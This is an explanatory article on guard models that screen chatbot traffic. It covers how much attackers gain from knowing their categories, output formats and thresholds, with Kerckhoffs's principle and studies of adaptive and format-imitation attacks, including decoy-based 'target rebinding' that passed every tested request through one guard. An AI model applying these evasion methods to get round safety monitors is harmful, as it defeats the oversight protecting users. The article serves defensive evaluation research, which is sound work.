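# AI guard models and attackers who know their categories, output format and thresholds

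## What does a guard model decide, and how?

A guard model, or guard, is an AI model that reads the messages going into or coming out of another AI system and judges whether they break a set of rules. Based on that judgement, ordinary software passes the message on, holds it for a human reviewer, or blocks it. Companies put guards around chatbots and other products built on large language models, the text-generating models behind services such as ChatGPT. Developers train large language models to refuse harmful requests, but the training doesn't always work. In *Taxonomy-Adaptive Moderation Model with Robust Guardrails for Large Language Models*, Nandwana, Lim and colleagues (2025) write that these models can still produce risky content when a request is adversarial or just ambiguous, and they treat the guard as an additional layer of defence.

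Attackers may know which categories of content a guard model forbids, what format its output takes, and the threshold at which the software blocks content. Each of these facts concerns a different part of the system, so we need to explain the parts before assessing how much the knowledge helps an attacker.

### One message through a guard

When a person types a request into a company's chatbot, software sends it to the guard model before the chatbot's own model receives it.

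The guard judges by a set of rules called its policy. Most policies include a list of forbidden categories, called the taxonomy. Roblox, the online games company where Nandwana and colleagues work, has 25 categories. Some would be on almost anyone's list, such as terrorism, child exploitation and hate speech. Others make sense mainly for a platform like Roblox's, such as soliciting donations or directing users to other sites.

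Software combines the policy and the request into a single prompt, which is the guard model's input. Nandwana and colleagues print one such prompt, which they used to label training examples for their own guard. It starts by giving the model the role of a content moderator and lists the community standards. The dialogue under review follows, made up of the chatbot's instructions, the user's input and the AI's output. The prompt ends with an instruction to return the verdict as JSON, a plain-text record format that programs can read. The record has one field, "violation", which is true or false.

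ByteChef's *Guardrails*, part of the manual for a product for building automated workflows, describes a slightly fuller answer format. The model must return a true-or-false flag and a confidence score between 0 and 1. ByteChef's software counts a violation if the flag is true or if the score is at or above a threshold, which is 0.7 unless the builder changes it. By default, an unflagged message with a score of 0.72 is therefore a violation, and so is a flagged one with a score of 0.3. If the violation is on the input side, the user gets a fixed refusal text and the chatbot's model never runs. The software also fails closed, meaning that it blocks when the guard's answer is unreadable, the score is out of range, or the call to the guard fails.

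A guard model produces a label or a number, and a few lines of code use it to decide what to block. TypeSafe's *Classifying RAG passages*, a tutorial on checking the documents that a search step fetches for a chatbot, divides the work the same way. The model scores each passage, and the developer's code picks the ones that go through. An operator can move the threshold in that code, to catch more harmful content or to bother fewer harmless users, without changing the model.

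Guards also check a lot of text that no user typed. *GOV.UK Chat Guardrails*, the developers' notes for the British government's chatbot, distinguishes input guardrails, which check the user's text for things like attempts to expose the system's hidden instructions, from output guardrails, which check the finished answer for personal data, illegal advice or political rhetoric. An AI agent that opens emails and web pages brings in still more text to check. An attacker may have written all of the text, as with a chat message, or only part of it, as with a paragraph planted on an otherwise legitimate web page. The guard may also receive an altered version of the text. In ByteChef, if the builder has switched on the rule-based checks, they mask items such as email addresses and secret keys before the model judges the text. For most checks, the model also receives the earlier turns of the conversation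 if the agent keeps them.

### Three designs

In *Same Attack, Different Judge*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran eight guards on the same material under the same policy. The guards use three different designs.

The simplest kind of guard model is a general-purpose language model prompted to act as a judge. *GOV.UK Chat Guardrails* describes its guardrails as another call to the language model. ByteChef's model-based checks use whatever chat model the builder connects, and ByteChef suggests a small, cheap one. This approach is flexible, because anyone who can write down a new rule can add it to the prompt. Li and colleagues tested five such judges: OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol, and three versions of GLM, a Chinese family of models. The judges were slow, with a median of roughly 4 to 24 seconds per decision. The service through which Li and colleagues reached the models did not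 return the probabilities that a model assigns to its own words, so they had each judge write a probability into its answer as its score. They regard such a self-reported number as weaker evidence of the model's confidence.

Another approach is to train a model only for safety classification. The best-known example is Llama Guard, a language model that Meta trained to sort text by a fixed taxonomy. Li and colleagues ran its third version, with 8 billion parameters, on their own machines. It returns one label, safe or unsafe, whereas the other designs can answer several questions about the same message. When Li and colleagues gave Llama Guard 3 a hundred tool results containing hidden instructions to an AI agent, it caught 30 of them. They attributed the misses to its categories, which cover harmful content but not hidden instructions.

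Nandwana and colleagues make the same complaint from the operator's side. Talk of dating may be fine in a product for adults but out of place in one for teenagers, and a guard with one built-in list can't serve both. Their own model, Roblox Guard 1.0, is meant to keep the specialist training without the fixed list. They trained it on more than 384,000 examples from several datasets and kept each dataset's own categories, so that this trained classifier would learn to apply whatever taxonomy came with the prompt, much as a prompted judge does. They also shuffled the order of the reasoning, label and category in the training answers to keep the model from depending on one output format.

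The newest design is the typed judge, and so far that mostly means Jev. The company TypeSafe AI released it in early access on September 15, 2026, according to AI Engineer's *Jev CEO*. Jev writes no text at all. A developer defines the questions in advance, and Jev returns a probability for every permitted answer. There are three main types of question:

- A Noul is a yes-or-no question, and the answer is the probability of yes.
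- A Choice has between 2 and 255 options that exclude one another.
- A Score has between 2 and 10 ordered levels, for example from harmless to severe.

TypeSafe trains Jev to be calibrated, so answers with a probability of 80% should be right about 80% of the time. For a Choice, Jev also reports a confidence, which Li and colleagues give as (n × p − 1) / (n − 1), where n is the number of options and p is the probability of the most likely one. With two options and p = 0.75, the confidence is 0.5. It is 0 when all options are equally likely and 1 when one option has all the probability.

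Developers send Jev the content under review in one field, which TypeSafe calls the state, and their questions in another. In a prompted judge, the policy and the content under review may be much closer together. TypeSafe acknowledges in its documentation that adversarial content in the state can still change Jev's answers, but gives no figure for how often. Jev is fast, with a median response time of 0.7 seconds in Li and colleagues' tests.

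### Jev's routing rules

TypeSafe has published a recipe for using Jev as a guard, and Li and colleagues adopted its strict version for all their judges. Software sends five questions with every message. Four are yes-or-no questions about a single hazard each: a jailbreak (an attempt to talk the chatbot's model out of its rules), a harmful request, medical advice, and self-harm. The fifth is a Score for severity, meaning how much harm would follow if the chatbot complied. The code then applies these rules:

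1. If any hazard probability is 0.70 or higher, block the message. For self-harm, send it to a support path instead.
2. If none is that high but at least one is 0.35 or higher, mark the message for review.
3. If a message marked for review has a severity of 2 or more, block it.
4. Pass everything else.

| Highest hazard probability | Severity | Action |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 1.0 | pass |
| 0.50 | 1.8 | review |
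| 0.50 | 2.2 | block |
| 0.75 | 1.0 | block |

The messages in the two middle rows have the same hazard probability, well below 0.70. Severity alone determines which one the software blocks outright and which one it holds for a human.

Severity can take a value like 1.8 because Jev averages the levels, weighting each by its probability. Jevals' *What is Jev?*, an explainer from outside the company, gives a customer support example in which Jev rated a customer's frustration on four levels from calm to angry. Jev gave "frustrated" a probability of 0.66 and reported an expected level of 2.34. Those figures would fit if the levels are numbered from 0 and the remaining probability went to "angry", since 0.66 × 2 + 0.34 × 3 = 2.34.

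By the same arithmetic, two messages can get different outcomes in the table even when the same severity level is by far the most likely for both. If Jev puts 80% probability on level 2 and 20% on level 3, the average is 2.2 and the software blocks the message. If the 20% is on level 1 instead, the average is 1.8 and the message goes to review.

Such a rule can give consistent results even when the severity value varies. When Li and colleagues sent identical messages again, Jev's severity value changed 75% of the time, but the action changed only 1% of the time, because most of the changes in the value were small and did not cross the threshold of 2.

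### What an outsider might know

A person outside the company could know any of four things about a guard, and could know one without the others.

- The policy: the forbidden categories and how the operator defines them. With Jev, the wording of the questions does this job.
- The prompt layout: the order in which the software arranges the policy and the content under review, and the marks that separate them. ByteChef's software wraps the user's text in a randomly generated fence and labels it as data. A reader of the manual knows that a fence exists but can't know what it will look like on the next request.
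- The output format: a lone true-or-false field, a flag with a score, a category label, or a set of probabilities.
- The threshold: 0.7 in ByteChef's default settings; 0.35, 0.70 and a severity of 2 in TypeSafe's recipe.

As these examples show, vendors publish some of this in their own manuals. Not every guard has all four parts. One that returns only a label gives the software no number to compare, so there is no threshold to learn. Even when there is a threshold, someone who knows that the software blocks at 0.70 doesn't know whether a given text would score 0.30 or 0.69, unless the system shows its scores or they can run the same guard privately.

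### Measuring a guard

A guard can fail by letting harmful content through or by stopping harmless content. Two measures describe how well it performs when nobody is attacking it. The detection rate is the share of harmful items it flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless items it flags. Artificial Analysis, a firm that benchmarks AI models, calls the detection rate recall. Instead of the false-positive rate, it reports specificity, the share of harmless items a guard allows. A specificity of 73% is a false-positive rate of 27%.

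Neither number means much alone. A guard that flagged every message would have a perfect detection rate, but it would make the product behind it unusable. Artificial Analysis points out that F1, a popular score that combines both kinds of error into one figure, doesn't show which kind a guard is making.

Li and colleagues measured both rates on 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests from JailbreakBench, a public test set. They counted a request as flagged if the software did anything other than pass it, such as blocking it or sending it for review.

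| Guard | Detection rate | False-positive rate | Median time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 79% | 27% | 0.7 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 79% | 15% | 4.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 81% | 17% | 3.9 |
| GLM-5.3 | 88% | 12% | 11.1 |
| GLM-5.2 | 81% | 9% | 8.7 |
| GLM-5.1 | 89% | 12% | 23.9 |

With a hundred requests of each kind, the six guards' detection rates are too close to rank confidently. Jev's false-positive rate does stand out, with a 95% confidence interval of 19% to 36%, entirely above GLM-5.2's interval of 4% to 15%. The harmless requests were written to closely resemble the harmful ones they are paired with, so all six guards would probably raise fewer false alarms on everyday traffic.

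These rates depend on the guard, the task and the threshold. Jev caught 97% of hidden instructions in tool results but only 62% of phishing emails. Prompt Guard 2, a small Meta classifier for injected instructions, would have caught none of the hidden instructions at a threshold of 0.5, because it scored nearly all of them close to zero. After Li and colleagues set a much lower threshold, its larger version caught 64%, with a false-positive rate of 5%.

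The central measure for a guard under attack is the bypass rate. Researchers first run harmful items through the guard without the attack and keep the ones it flags. They then add the attack to those items and count the share that now passes. In Li and colleagues' study, Jev flagged 79 of the 100 harmful requests before one such attack was added. Under the attack, 12 of those 79 moved from block to review and 7 moved to pass. Only the 7 that passed count as bypasses, so the bypass rate is 7 out of 79, or about 9%.

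The calculation excludes the other 21 requests because they already passed without the attack. Including them would give the attack an apparent success rate of 28%, but three quarters of those successes would be Jev's ordinary misses. A guard that misses many requests would then look easy to attack even if the attack had no effect.

Because the bypass rate counts only items the guard flagged before the attack, it doesn't measure how much the guard caught to begin with. Anyone choosing a guard therefore needs the detection rate too. For example, a guard that flags 90 of 100 harmful items and misses 18 of those under attack would have a bypass rate of 20% and still stop 72 items. A guard that flags 50 and misses 5 of those under attack would have a bypass rate of only 10% but stop just 45. If d is the detection rate and b is the bypass rate, the share of harmful items the guard still stops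 is d × (1 − b), assuming that items it missed before the attack stay missed.

Some guards give different verdicts on the same message. On repeated requests from JailbreakBench, the five prompted judges switched action between 4.8% and 8.6% of the time, compared with 1% for Jev. A 5% bypass rate would therefore be hard to tell from noise for most of those judges, but would be a small but real effect for Jev.

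An attempt that gets past the guard may still fail to get harmful help, because the chatbot's own model may refuse. The attack success rate is the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's goal against the whole system, guard and main model together. If 9% of attempts pass the guard and the main model complies with a third of those, the attack success rate is 3%. Li and colleagues use "attack success rate" to mean a bypass rate, and they acknowledge that they recorded only whether each judge passed a message, not what the assistant would have written next.

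## Why assume that the attacker knows the guard's design?

A guard's bypass rate depends partly on how much the attacker knows, so researchers have to decide what knowledge to assume before they measure it. Security researchers usually assume that the attacker knows the whole design. The reasons date back to the nineteenth century, when armies had to work out how much the enemy could learn about a cipher without being able to read their messages.

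### Kerckhoffs's principle

In January 1883, the Dutch linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs published the first part of *La cryptographie militaire*, which set out six requirements for an army's cipher. The second was that the system must not need secrecy and could fall into enemy hands without causing trouble. The third was that officers must be able to remember the key without written notes and change it when they liked. In *Kerckhoffs' Principle*, Petitcolas (2023) gives the modern version, which is that security must rest on the choice of key alone and that designers should treat everything else, including the algorithm, as public knowledge.

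Kerckhoffs had a practical reason. Two people exchanging letters for a month can invent almost any scheme, but an army needs one that many officers can use for years. By "secret" he meant the physical parts of a system, such as tables, code dictionaries and machines. He saw no need to suspect anyone of treachery, because if too many people carry these things, the army risks losing them in every engagement one of those people joins. He also recalled that during Napoleon's war in Spain, a Spaniard stole the French commander Suchet's cipher and used it to help his compatriots retake two towns.

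Claude Shannon, who founded information theory, gave the idea a mathematical form in *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* in 1949. He defined a secrecy system as a set of reversible transformations T₁, T₂, …, Tₘ, one for each key, and the probability of choosing each key. The sender picks key i and turns the message M into the cryptogram E = TᵢM. The enemy knows every transformation and every probability, but not which key the sender picked.

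A simple substitution cipher, which replaces each letter of the alphabet with another, has 26! possible keys, or about 4 × 10²⁶. Its secrecy comes entirely from the enemy not knowing which of these keys the sender used. A system with only one key has no secrecy, because the enemy can decrypt a message exactly as the receiver does.

Even a huge number of possible keys may not protect a cipher, because each use of a key reveals a little about it. Shannon calculated that about 30 letters of intercepted text usually leave only one plausible solution to a substitution cipher in English.

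Under Kerckhoffs's principle, designers assume that the attacker knows the system's design, but they don't have to publish anything. An army could follow the principle and still keep its cipher machines locked up.

### Does a guard have a key?

A key is short, random and easy to replace. If an enemy learns the key, an army can pick another the same day. Replacing the whole cipher system would mean designing a new one and teaching it to every officer. For the principle to work the same way for guards, some part of a guard has to serve as the key.

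*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a guide to testing machine-learning defences, sets two conditions for a defence to legitimately rely on a secret. The defender must be able to replace the secret easily, and an attacker who can query the system must not be able to extract any information about it. The second condition is harder for a classifier such as a guard model to meet than for a cipher. A guard classifies whatever the attacker sends, and the attacker can often tell whether it passed, whereas the receiver of encrypted messages doesn't decrypt messages for the enemy on request.

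Some researchers have built classifiers with real keys:

- Taran, Rezaeifar and Voloshynovskiy (2018), in *Bridging machine learning and cryptography in defence against adversarial attacks*, proposed a defence whose attacker knows the architecture and the training data and can see the classifier's output for any input, but doesn't have the key.
- In *Block-wise Image Transformation with Secret Key for Adversarially Robust Defense* (2020), the key controls how software transforms each image before the model receives it. The owner can replace a compromised key, but only by retraining the model.
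- *Provable Adversarial Detection* (2026) describes a detector whose attacker knows everything except one fixed string of secret bits. The attacker assigns probabilities to the possible strings, much as Shannon's enemy does with keys.

Most guards have nothing comparable to a key. The policy can't be one, because users need to know roughly what the rules are, and an operator can't choose new rules at random when the old ones leak. The output format can't be one either, because there are only a few sensible ways to write a verdict and the operator's software depends on a particular one.

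A threshold is easier to change, but one between 0 and 1 with two decimal places has only about a hundred possible values, and round ones such as 0.5 and 0.7 are more likely than the rest. Changing it also changes the guard's detection and false-positive rates, so the operator isn't free to pick a value at random.

A model's weights, the numbers set during training, are too numerous to guess easily. But replacing them means retraining the model, and the makers of several popular guards publish them for free.

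Shannon wrote that if a codebreaker doesn't know which type of cipher the enemy used, the type can count as part of the key. If an outsider knows that a company uses one of ten guards with one of a hundred thresholds, then by this reasoning the company's key has 1,000 possible values. That is far fewer than the 4 × 10²⁶ possible keys of a substitution cipher, which people can solve by hand.

The closest thing to a key in the guards described so far is ByteChef's random fence, which changes with every request. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* allows the defender to keep this kind of secret, randomness drawn afresh each time from a distribution that the attacker may know. But the fence only helps the model tell the content under review from its own instructions. It doesn't improve the model's judgement of that content, so it doesn't hinder an attacker who makes no attempt to blur the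 boundary.

Cryptographers can publish a cipher's design and still rely on a secret key, but the operator of a guard has very little left to hide once its design is known. The guard's security then depends mostly on how well it judges content.

### How machine learning took up the principle

Researchers applied this reasoning to classifiers well before chatbots had guards. *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (2014), about an older kind of classifier, lists five components an attacker might know about, including the features a classifier uses, its learning algorithm and the trained classifier itself. It describes perfect knowledge as the typical assumption, and says that a researcher who assumes less is relying on secrets and should be able to justify them.

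Experiments in image recognition made it standard practice to assume that the attacker knows the defence's design. An adversarial example is an image that someone has altered, often invisibly, so that a classifier gives it the wrong label. By 2017 many researchers had given up on labelling such images correctly and were trying to detect and reject them. Some of their detectors were separate neural networks that classified inputs as malicious or benign, which is close to what a guard does for a chatbot.

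*Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) tested ten detectors from seven papers against three attackers. The zero-knowledge attacker doesn't know that a detector exists. The limited-knowledge attacker knows the detector's type and training method but doesn't have the trained model. The perfect-knowledge attacker also has the trained model.

On images of handwritten digits, one detector caught 98.5% of the adversarial examples that Carlini and Wagner made without trying to evade it. When they designed the examples to evade the detector, their attack succeeded every time. The images needed only about 10% more alteration, on average, than they did against an undefended classifier.

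Five of the ten detectors gave no extra protection against the perfect-knowledge attacker, three gave only a little, and two helped only on simple images. Even against the attacker who didn't know the detectors were there, six of the ten did much worse than their inventors had believed, because the inventors had tested them against weak attacks.

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) studied nine defences whose inventors claimed they could resist a fully informed attacker. All nine came from papers accepted that year by a leading machine-learning conference, and seven relied on the same effect. Standard attacks follow a gradient, a calculation of which small changes push the classifier toward a mistake. The seven defences made the gradient useless, so standard attacks failed, but small changes could still cause mistakes. Attacks built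 for these defences broke six completely and one partly.

A defence that randomly resized and padded images had kept 32.8% accuracy under its inventors' own strongest attack. They had dismissed a broader attack as "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues then ran an attack that took account of the randomness, and accuracy fell to zero. They knew the distribution of the random choices but not the choices themselves, so the choices were a legitimate secret. Even a random, replaceable secret may not make the attacker's task hard.

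The two remaining defences both relied on training the classifier on adversarial examples, and Athalye and colleagues couldn't reduce the robustness that the defences' inventors had claimed. That robustness was modest, with accuracy under attack of 47% for one and 15% for the other. But the inventors had measured it against strong attacks, and it held up after they published the designs.

Athalye and colleagues also defined an adaptive attack as one that the attacker designs after the defender has completely specified the defence, using that knowledge. If the defender then changes anything, someone has to design a new attack. They argued that a convincing test should at least let the attacker know the architecture and the training algorithm, and send queries.

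Inventors began to run adaptive attacks on their own defences, but these attacks could miss weaknesses. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Florian Tramèr and three colleagues broke thirteen more published defences that had withstood their inventors' adaptive attacks. Because one successful attack is enough to break a defence, a defender has to show that none exists. A failed attack isn't enough to show this, since the person running it may not have tried hard enough or may have had little reason to want it to succeed.

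The lesson about testing applies to guards too, since a guard can catch nearly all the attacks in a public collection and still do badly against someone who has studied the guard. The figures don't carry over, because Carlini and Wagner had the detector's weights and could change every pixel by tiny amounts. An attacker who rewrites an email to get past a guard behind a paid service doesn't have the weights and can't make such small changes. Tests of today's guards against attacks tailored to them have given much more mixed results than the 100% above.

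Researchers who work on text make the same assumption. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) notes that full access has become the most common setting in robustness research, because it permits the strongest attacks and so gives the most accurate measure of a defence. *Adversarially Robust Detection of Harmful Online Content* (2025) assumes that attackers know the details of the detector, partly because of Kerckhoffs's principle and partly because real attackers often do. Many detectors have public source code, and attackers can infer how others work or steal them by breaking into a network. Defenders often don't know which attack to expect.

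### Three levels of knowledge

Full knowledge is one end of a scale. For their comparison of Jev with other guards, Li and colleagues defined three levels:

- **K0:** The attacker sees only what the software does with a message, such as passing or blocking it.
- **K1:** The attacker also knows the questions that the guard answers, for example from the vendor's published recipe.
- **K2:** The attacker buys access to the same guard and tests texts on it privately, as often as they like.

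At every level, the questions and the thresholds stay under the operator's control.

Li and colleagues treat K1 as the realistic default for Jev, because TypeSafe has published its questions word for word. They consider K2 realistic too, because Jev costs $0.042 per million tokens (a token is a word or part of one). If a request and its questions come to 500 tokens, an attacker could send 2,000 requests for about four cents. The attacker would run these tests on their own account, where the operator of the target system couldn't see them.

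None of these levels matches Carlini and Wagner's perfect-knowledge attacker, who has the model itself. TypeSafe sells Jev's answers but not its weights, so outside researchers have had to test Jev with less knowledge than they would assume an attacker has against a typical image classifier. Anyone who downloads Llama Guard 3, however, has its weights. When two guards have similar bypass rates, it therefore matters whether their testers had the same access to both.

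TypeSafe's recipe contains both the questions and the thresholds, but an operator may have changed either. Jev's answers depend on how the developer words the question, so a K2 attacker who has to guess the wording is practising on a slightly different guard from the deployed one. If the operator uses the recipe unchanged, an attacker who has read it can practise with the same questions and thresholds.

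### What vendors publish

Whether K1 is a fair default for other guards depends on what their vendors disclose. Vendors have good reason to disclose a lot, because a developer can't write code that acts on a verdict without knowing its format, or set a sensible threshold without knowing the scale. The easiest way to give thousands of customers this information is to put it on a public page. Kerckhoffs's objection to code dictionaries also applies here, since too many people need the information for it to stay secret.

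| Guard | What anyone can learn | What an outsider may still not know |
|---|---|---|
| Jev with TypeSafe's recipe | The five questions, the thresholds and the price | The weights, and any changes the operator made |
| Llama Guard 3 | The categories, the output labels and the weights | Whether a particular product uses it |
| ByteChef's model-based checks | The output format and the default threshold of 0.7 | The next random fence, the model and the builder's settings |

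Li and colleagues write that an attacker never has to guess the questions, "only read the cookbook". TypeSafe discloses the recipe, and its documentation also lists nine known weaknesses in Jev, though it gives no measurements of them.

Meta has disclosed even more. It has released the Llama Guard models, and it documents Llama Guard 2 in a section of its website on model cards and prompt formats.

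OpenAI's moderation system also sorts text by a fixed taxonomy. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World*, a 2023 conference paper by OpenAI researchers, describes how they built the system. Operators sometimes disclose details of their own, as Roblox and the British government's developers have done.

Open-weight guards are popular. *Peering Behind the Shield* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports that Llama Guard 3 was downloaded 335,571 times from the model-sharing site Hugging Face in March 2025, and gives a figure of 1,021,359 for AegisPermissive, a guard built by further training the original Llama Guard. Many people could therefore have a copy, although downloads don't show how many products use a guard, because one developer may download it many times. If a company trains one of these models further, outsiders won't have the exact guard, but they can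 still get the model it started from.

Even if an operator discloses nothing, outsiders can learn something about its guard by using the service. Yang and colleagues identified which of several open guards a chatbot was using, but only in test systems they had built. Yao, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Black-Box Guardrail Reverse-Engineering Attack*, approximated the rules of three commercial chatbots from their replies for under $85, although replies alone don't show whether the guard or the main model refused a request.

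K1 is therefore a reasonable default for any guard that follows a vendor's published settings. It is less certain for a company that wrote its own policy, trained its own model and published neither. Such a company could fairly claim an attacker starts at K0, but it would be unwise to assume the attacker stays there.

### The objection that most attackers know little

Many people who type a forbidden request into a chatbot have probably never heard of a guard model. A guard may therefore rarely face an expert attacker, which is an argument against judging it by one. Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025) partly accept this argument in *The Pitfalls of “Security by Obscurity”*. They call the idea that hiding a system helps to protect it "in a technical sense correct", since attackers first have to work out what they are facing, but they warn against relying on secrecy as the main protection.

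In 1949, Shannon defended the assumption that the enemy knows the system against a similar objection. He admitted that it could look unrealistic, because codebreakers often don't know which system the enemy is using. But he argued that it was pessimistic and therefore safe, and "in the long run realistic", because the users of any system must expect the enemy to find it out eventually.

Keeping a guard's design secret may not protect it for long, because only one person has to study the guard and others can copy the result. Kerckhoffs saw the same problem with ciphers, where an enemy who has worked out one message can immediately read every other message in the same key. A text that gets past a guard because of a general weakness can work for anyone who pastes it in, until the operator changes something. Computer security has had channels for sharing such discoveries since the email lists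 of the late 1980s. Jailbreaks have spread too, and researchers have collected and studied prompts that people wrote by hand to get around chatbots' rules.

Carlini and Wagner's results can show how much this matters. Their best-known case, the detector that caught 98.5% of attacks not made for it, missed 1.5% of those and all of the tailored ones. If a share q of attackers has the tailored attack, the share of attacks that get through is:

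(1 − q) × 1.5% + q × 100%

If one attacker in a hundred uses it, about 2.5% of attacks get through, and the detector still looks excellent. If half of them use it, about 51% get through. The detector is the same in both cases, and the difference comes from q, which the defender doesn't control and can't easily measure.

The gap between the two kinds of attack would probably be smaller for a real guard, which weakens the argument. If a guard misses 10% of ordinary attacks and 15% of fitted ones, it hardly matters how many attackers are experts. An operator can't know how large the gap is without running both tests. The test with an uninformed attacker estimates how much the guard will let through while its weaknesses are unknown, and the test with an informed one shows how much it could let through after someone shares them.

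Operators might plan to change a guard when its weaknesses get out, instead of making it withstand an expert forever, but they would have trouble telling when a change is needed. The harmful messages that a guard passes look the same in its records as all the other messages it passed. Kerckhoffs's opponents defended a similar plan by saying that orders in wartime matter for only three or four hours and that an army can always change the key. He agreed that officers must be able to change keys, but thought it a mistake to count on their managing it throughout a long campaign.

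## Can text that imitates the guard's format change its verdict?

Anyone who reads a vendor's manual can learn what a guard's prompts, records and verdicts look like and write content that resembles them, a technique called format imitation. Two studies from October 2026 reported very different results. In one, an imitation got all 75 harmful requests past a guard that had flagged every one of them without it. In the other, eight imitations got no requests past Jev when it was moderating a chatbot, but some of them worked when it was checking emails. The studies mostly imitated different things, so they tested different weaknesses, although those weaknesses share a cause.

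### One stream of text

A language model used as a judge reads its instructions and the material it evaluates as a single sequence of tokens. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues, 2026) expresses the verdict as R = P(X, C), where X is the material to evaluate and C is the context, such as the instructions and criteria. The formula treats X and C as separate inputs, but the developer's software has to join them into one text, and the model has to infer which part is which. If X looks enough like C, the model can mistake it for part of the task.

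Databases had a similar weakness. Many websites built database commands by pasting in whatever a visitor typed, so a visitor could type something that the database would run. Programmers fixed this by sending the command and the visitor's input separately. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, David C argues that language models allow no such fix because they only predict the next token from the tokens so far and don't inherently distinguish instructions from data. Developers can mark the data or train a model to give instructions priority, but he thinks these measures may never work as completely as the fix for databases did.

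Schneier on Security's *LLMs' Data-Control Path Insecurity* (2024) compares the problem to a flaw in the old American telephone network. Control signals travelled on the same line as callers' voices, so anyone who whistled the right tone could operate the switches. AT&T solved this by redesigning the switches and moving the signals to a separate channel.

Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, trace the problem to how a language model represents text. The model first turns each token into a list of numbers that is the same no matter who wrote the token, so the word "unsafe" starts out identical in an operator's policy and in an attacker's message. Later steps take account of context, including any marks around the content, but an attacker can often write those marks too. The argument doesn't cover systems that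 process instructions and content separately. Jev receives its questions and the content separately, but outsiders can't check whether the two stay separate inside the model.

Chatbots use tags to mark the source of each part of the text, such as the developer, the user or a web page. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) measured how much these tags affect a model. They put identical passages of web text under different tags and trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict the tag from the model's internal activity. Since the passages were the same, the probe could only learn the effect of the tag.

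The probe was then run on a short conversation about gardening, using OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b. When the tags were correct, it gave passages written in one role's style an average probability of 85% of belonging to that role. The average was 83% with no tags and 85% with another role's tag. In this model, writing style mattered far more than the tag.

Guards sometimes answer a message instead of classifying it. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) found that Nemotron-Safety-8B did this in 13.6% of its responses and Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B in 11.1%.

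### Persuasion, false records and the wrong text

Suppose an examiner is marking a student's paper. The student could write a plea on it, attach a forged note saying that a colleague had already passed it, or slip a better paper into the folder for the examiner to mark instead. In the last case, the examiner's judgement is sound, but the mark is for the wrong paper.

A guard can fail through persuasion, when it follows an instruction or accepts an argument in the content it is checking. Malwarebytes' *Researchers break OpenAI guardrails* (2025) reports a case from October 2025 in which the security company HiddenLayer got the judge in OpenAI's Guardrails toolkit to lower its confidence score and accept a prompt it would normally reject. OpenAI had warned developers in December 2023 that guards built on language models have the same vulnerabilities as those models.

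A guard can mistake text in the content for the result of an earlier check and count this false record as evidence. It can also judge the wrong text if an attacker imitates the guard's whole task, including a harmless text to judge. Kanwat (2026), in *Fooling LLM Safety Guards into Judging the Wrong Text*, calls the second error target rebinding and the harmless text a decoy.

Telling a guard to ignore instructions in the content may help against persuasion, but it doesn't help against a decoy, which works without instructions. When Kanwat added such a warning to the guard's policy, the bypass rate didn't change.

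Researchers can tell persuasion from target rebinding by making the decoy harmful. This shouldn't change the verdict if the guard is following an instruction to approve the content, but it should make the guard flag the message again if it is judging the decoy.

### Kanwat's test on 75 requests

Kanwat's main test used Shieldstral, a 3-billion-parameter guard from Mistral AI. The developer tells Shieldstral how strict to be and gives it a yes-or-no question about whether the content is unsafe. The score is the probability of "yes" divided by the sum of the probabilities of "yes" and "no". The test used a threshold of 0.5.

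The attacker in this test could write only the content under review and never saw a score. The harmful request had to stay in the content, unedited and readable, so that the main model would receive it if the guard let the content through. This rule excluded attacks that disguise the request.

Kanwat pre-registered the test by writing down predictions and fixing the procedure before running it, which stops researchers from choosing whichever analysis looks best afterwards. Kanwat took 100 previously unused requests from AdvBench, a public collection of harmful requests, and kept the 75 that Shieldstral scored above 0.9 without an attack.

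| What the attacker added | Share of the 75 requests that passed |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% |
| Harmless filler of similar length | 0% |
| An instruction to disregard the request | 0% |
| An imitation of part of the task | 0% to 9% |
| An imitation of the whole task, with a harmless decoy | 100% |

With 75 requests, a result of 0% could reflect a true rate of up to 5%, and a result of 100% could reflect a true rate as low as 95%, so chance can't explain a gap this large. The attack lowered the median score from 0.986 to 0.016, and 84% of the requests would have passed even at a threshold of 0.1.

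Adding the instruction to the full imitation lowered the bypass rate to 92%. The rate should have risen if Shieldstral had been following the attacker's instructions.

The decoys provide more direct evidence. In a follow-up on 39 requests, the attack always worked with a harmless decoy and never with one that Shieldstral would have flagged on its own. In a larger run with 150 requests and 40 decoys, decoys that scored below 0.1 on their own got 98% of the requests through, and those that scored above 0.9 got none through.

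One borderline decoy scored 0.03 by itself, but messages containing it had a median score of 0.71, and only a third of them passed. The original request was still affecting the score, so Shieldstral wasn't just scoring the decoy in its place.

Some of this evidence is weaker than the headline result. Kanwat planned to include a harmful decoy in the pre-registered run, but the chosen decoy scored only 0.03, so the clean comparison comes from later, exploratory runs. Kanwat also predicted a rank correlation of −0.8 or stronger between a decoy's own score and its bypass rate, where −1 means that a more harmful decoy always got fewer requests through. The estimate was −0.84, but its 95% interval, from −0.93 to −0.67, includes correlations weaker than predicted.

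The cause inside the model is still unknown. Kanwat copied internal activity from one run of the guard into another to find which parts of the text determined the verdict, but the experiment didn't identify them. The evidence for target rebinding therefore comes only from Shieldstral's behaviour.

Forged approvals worked much less well against the same guard. In a separate control, Kanwat tried four kinds on 200 harmful items that Shieldstral flags. Between 6% and 19% of the items passed, compared with 96% when the text imitated the whole task.

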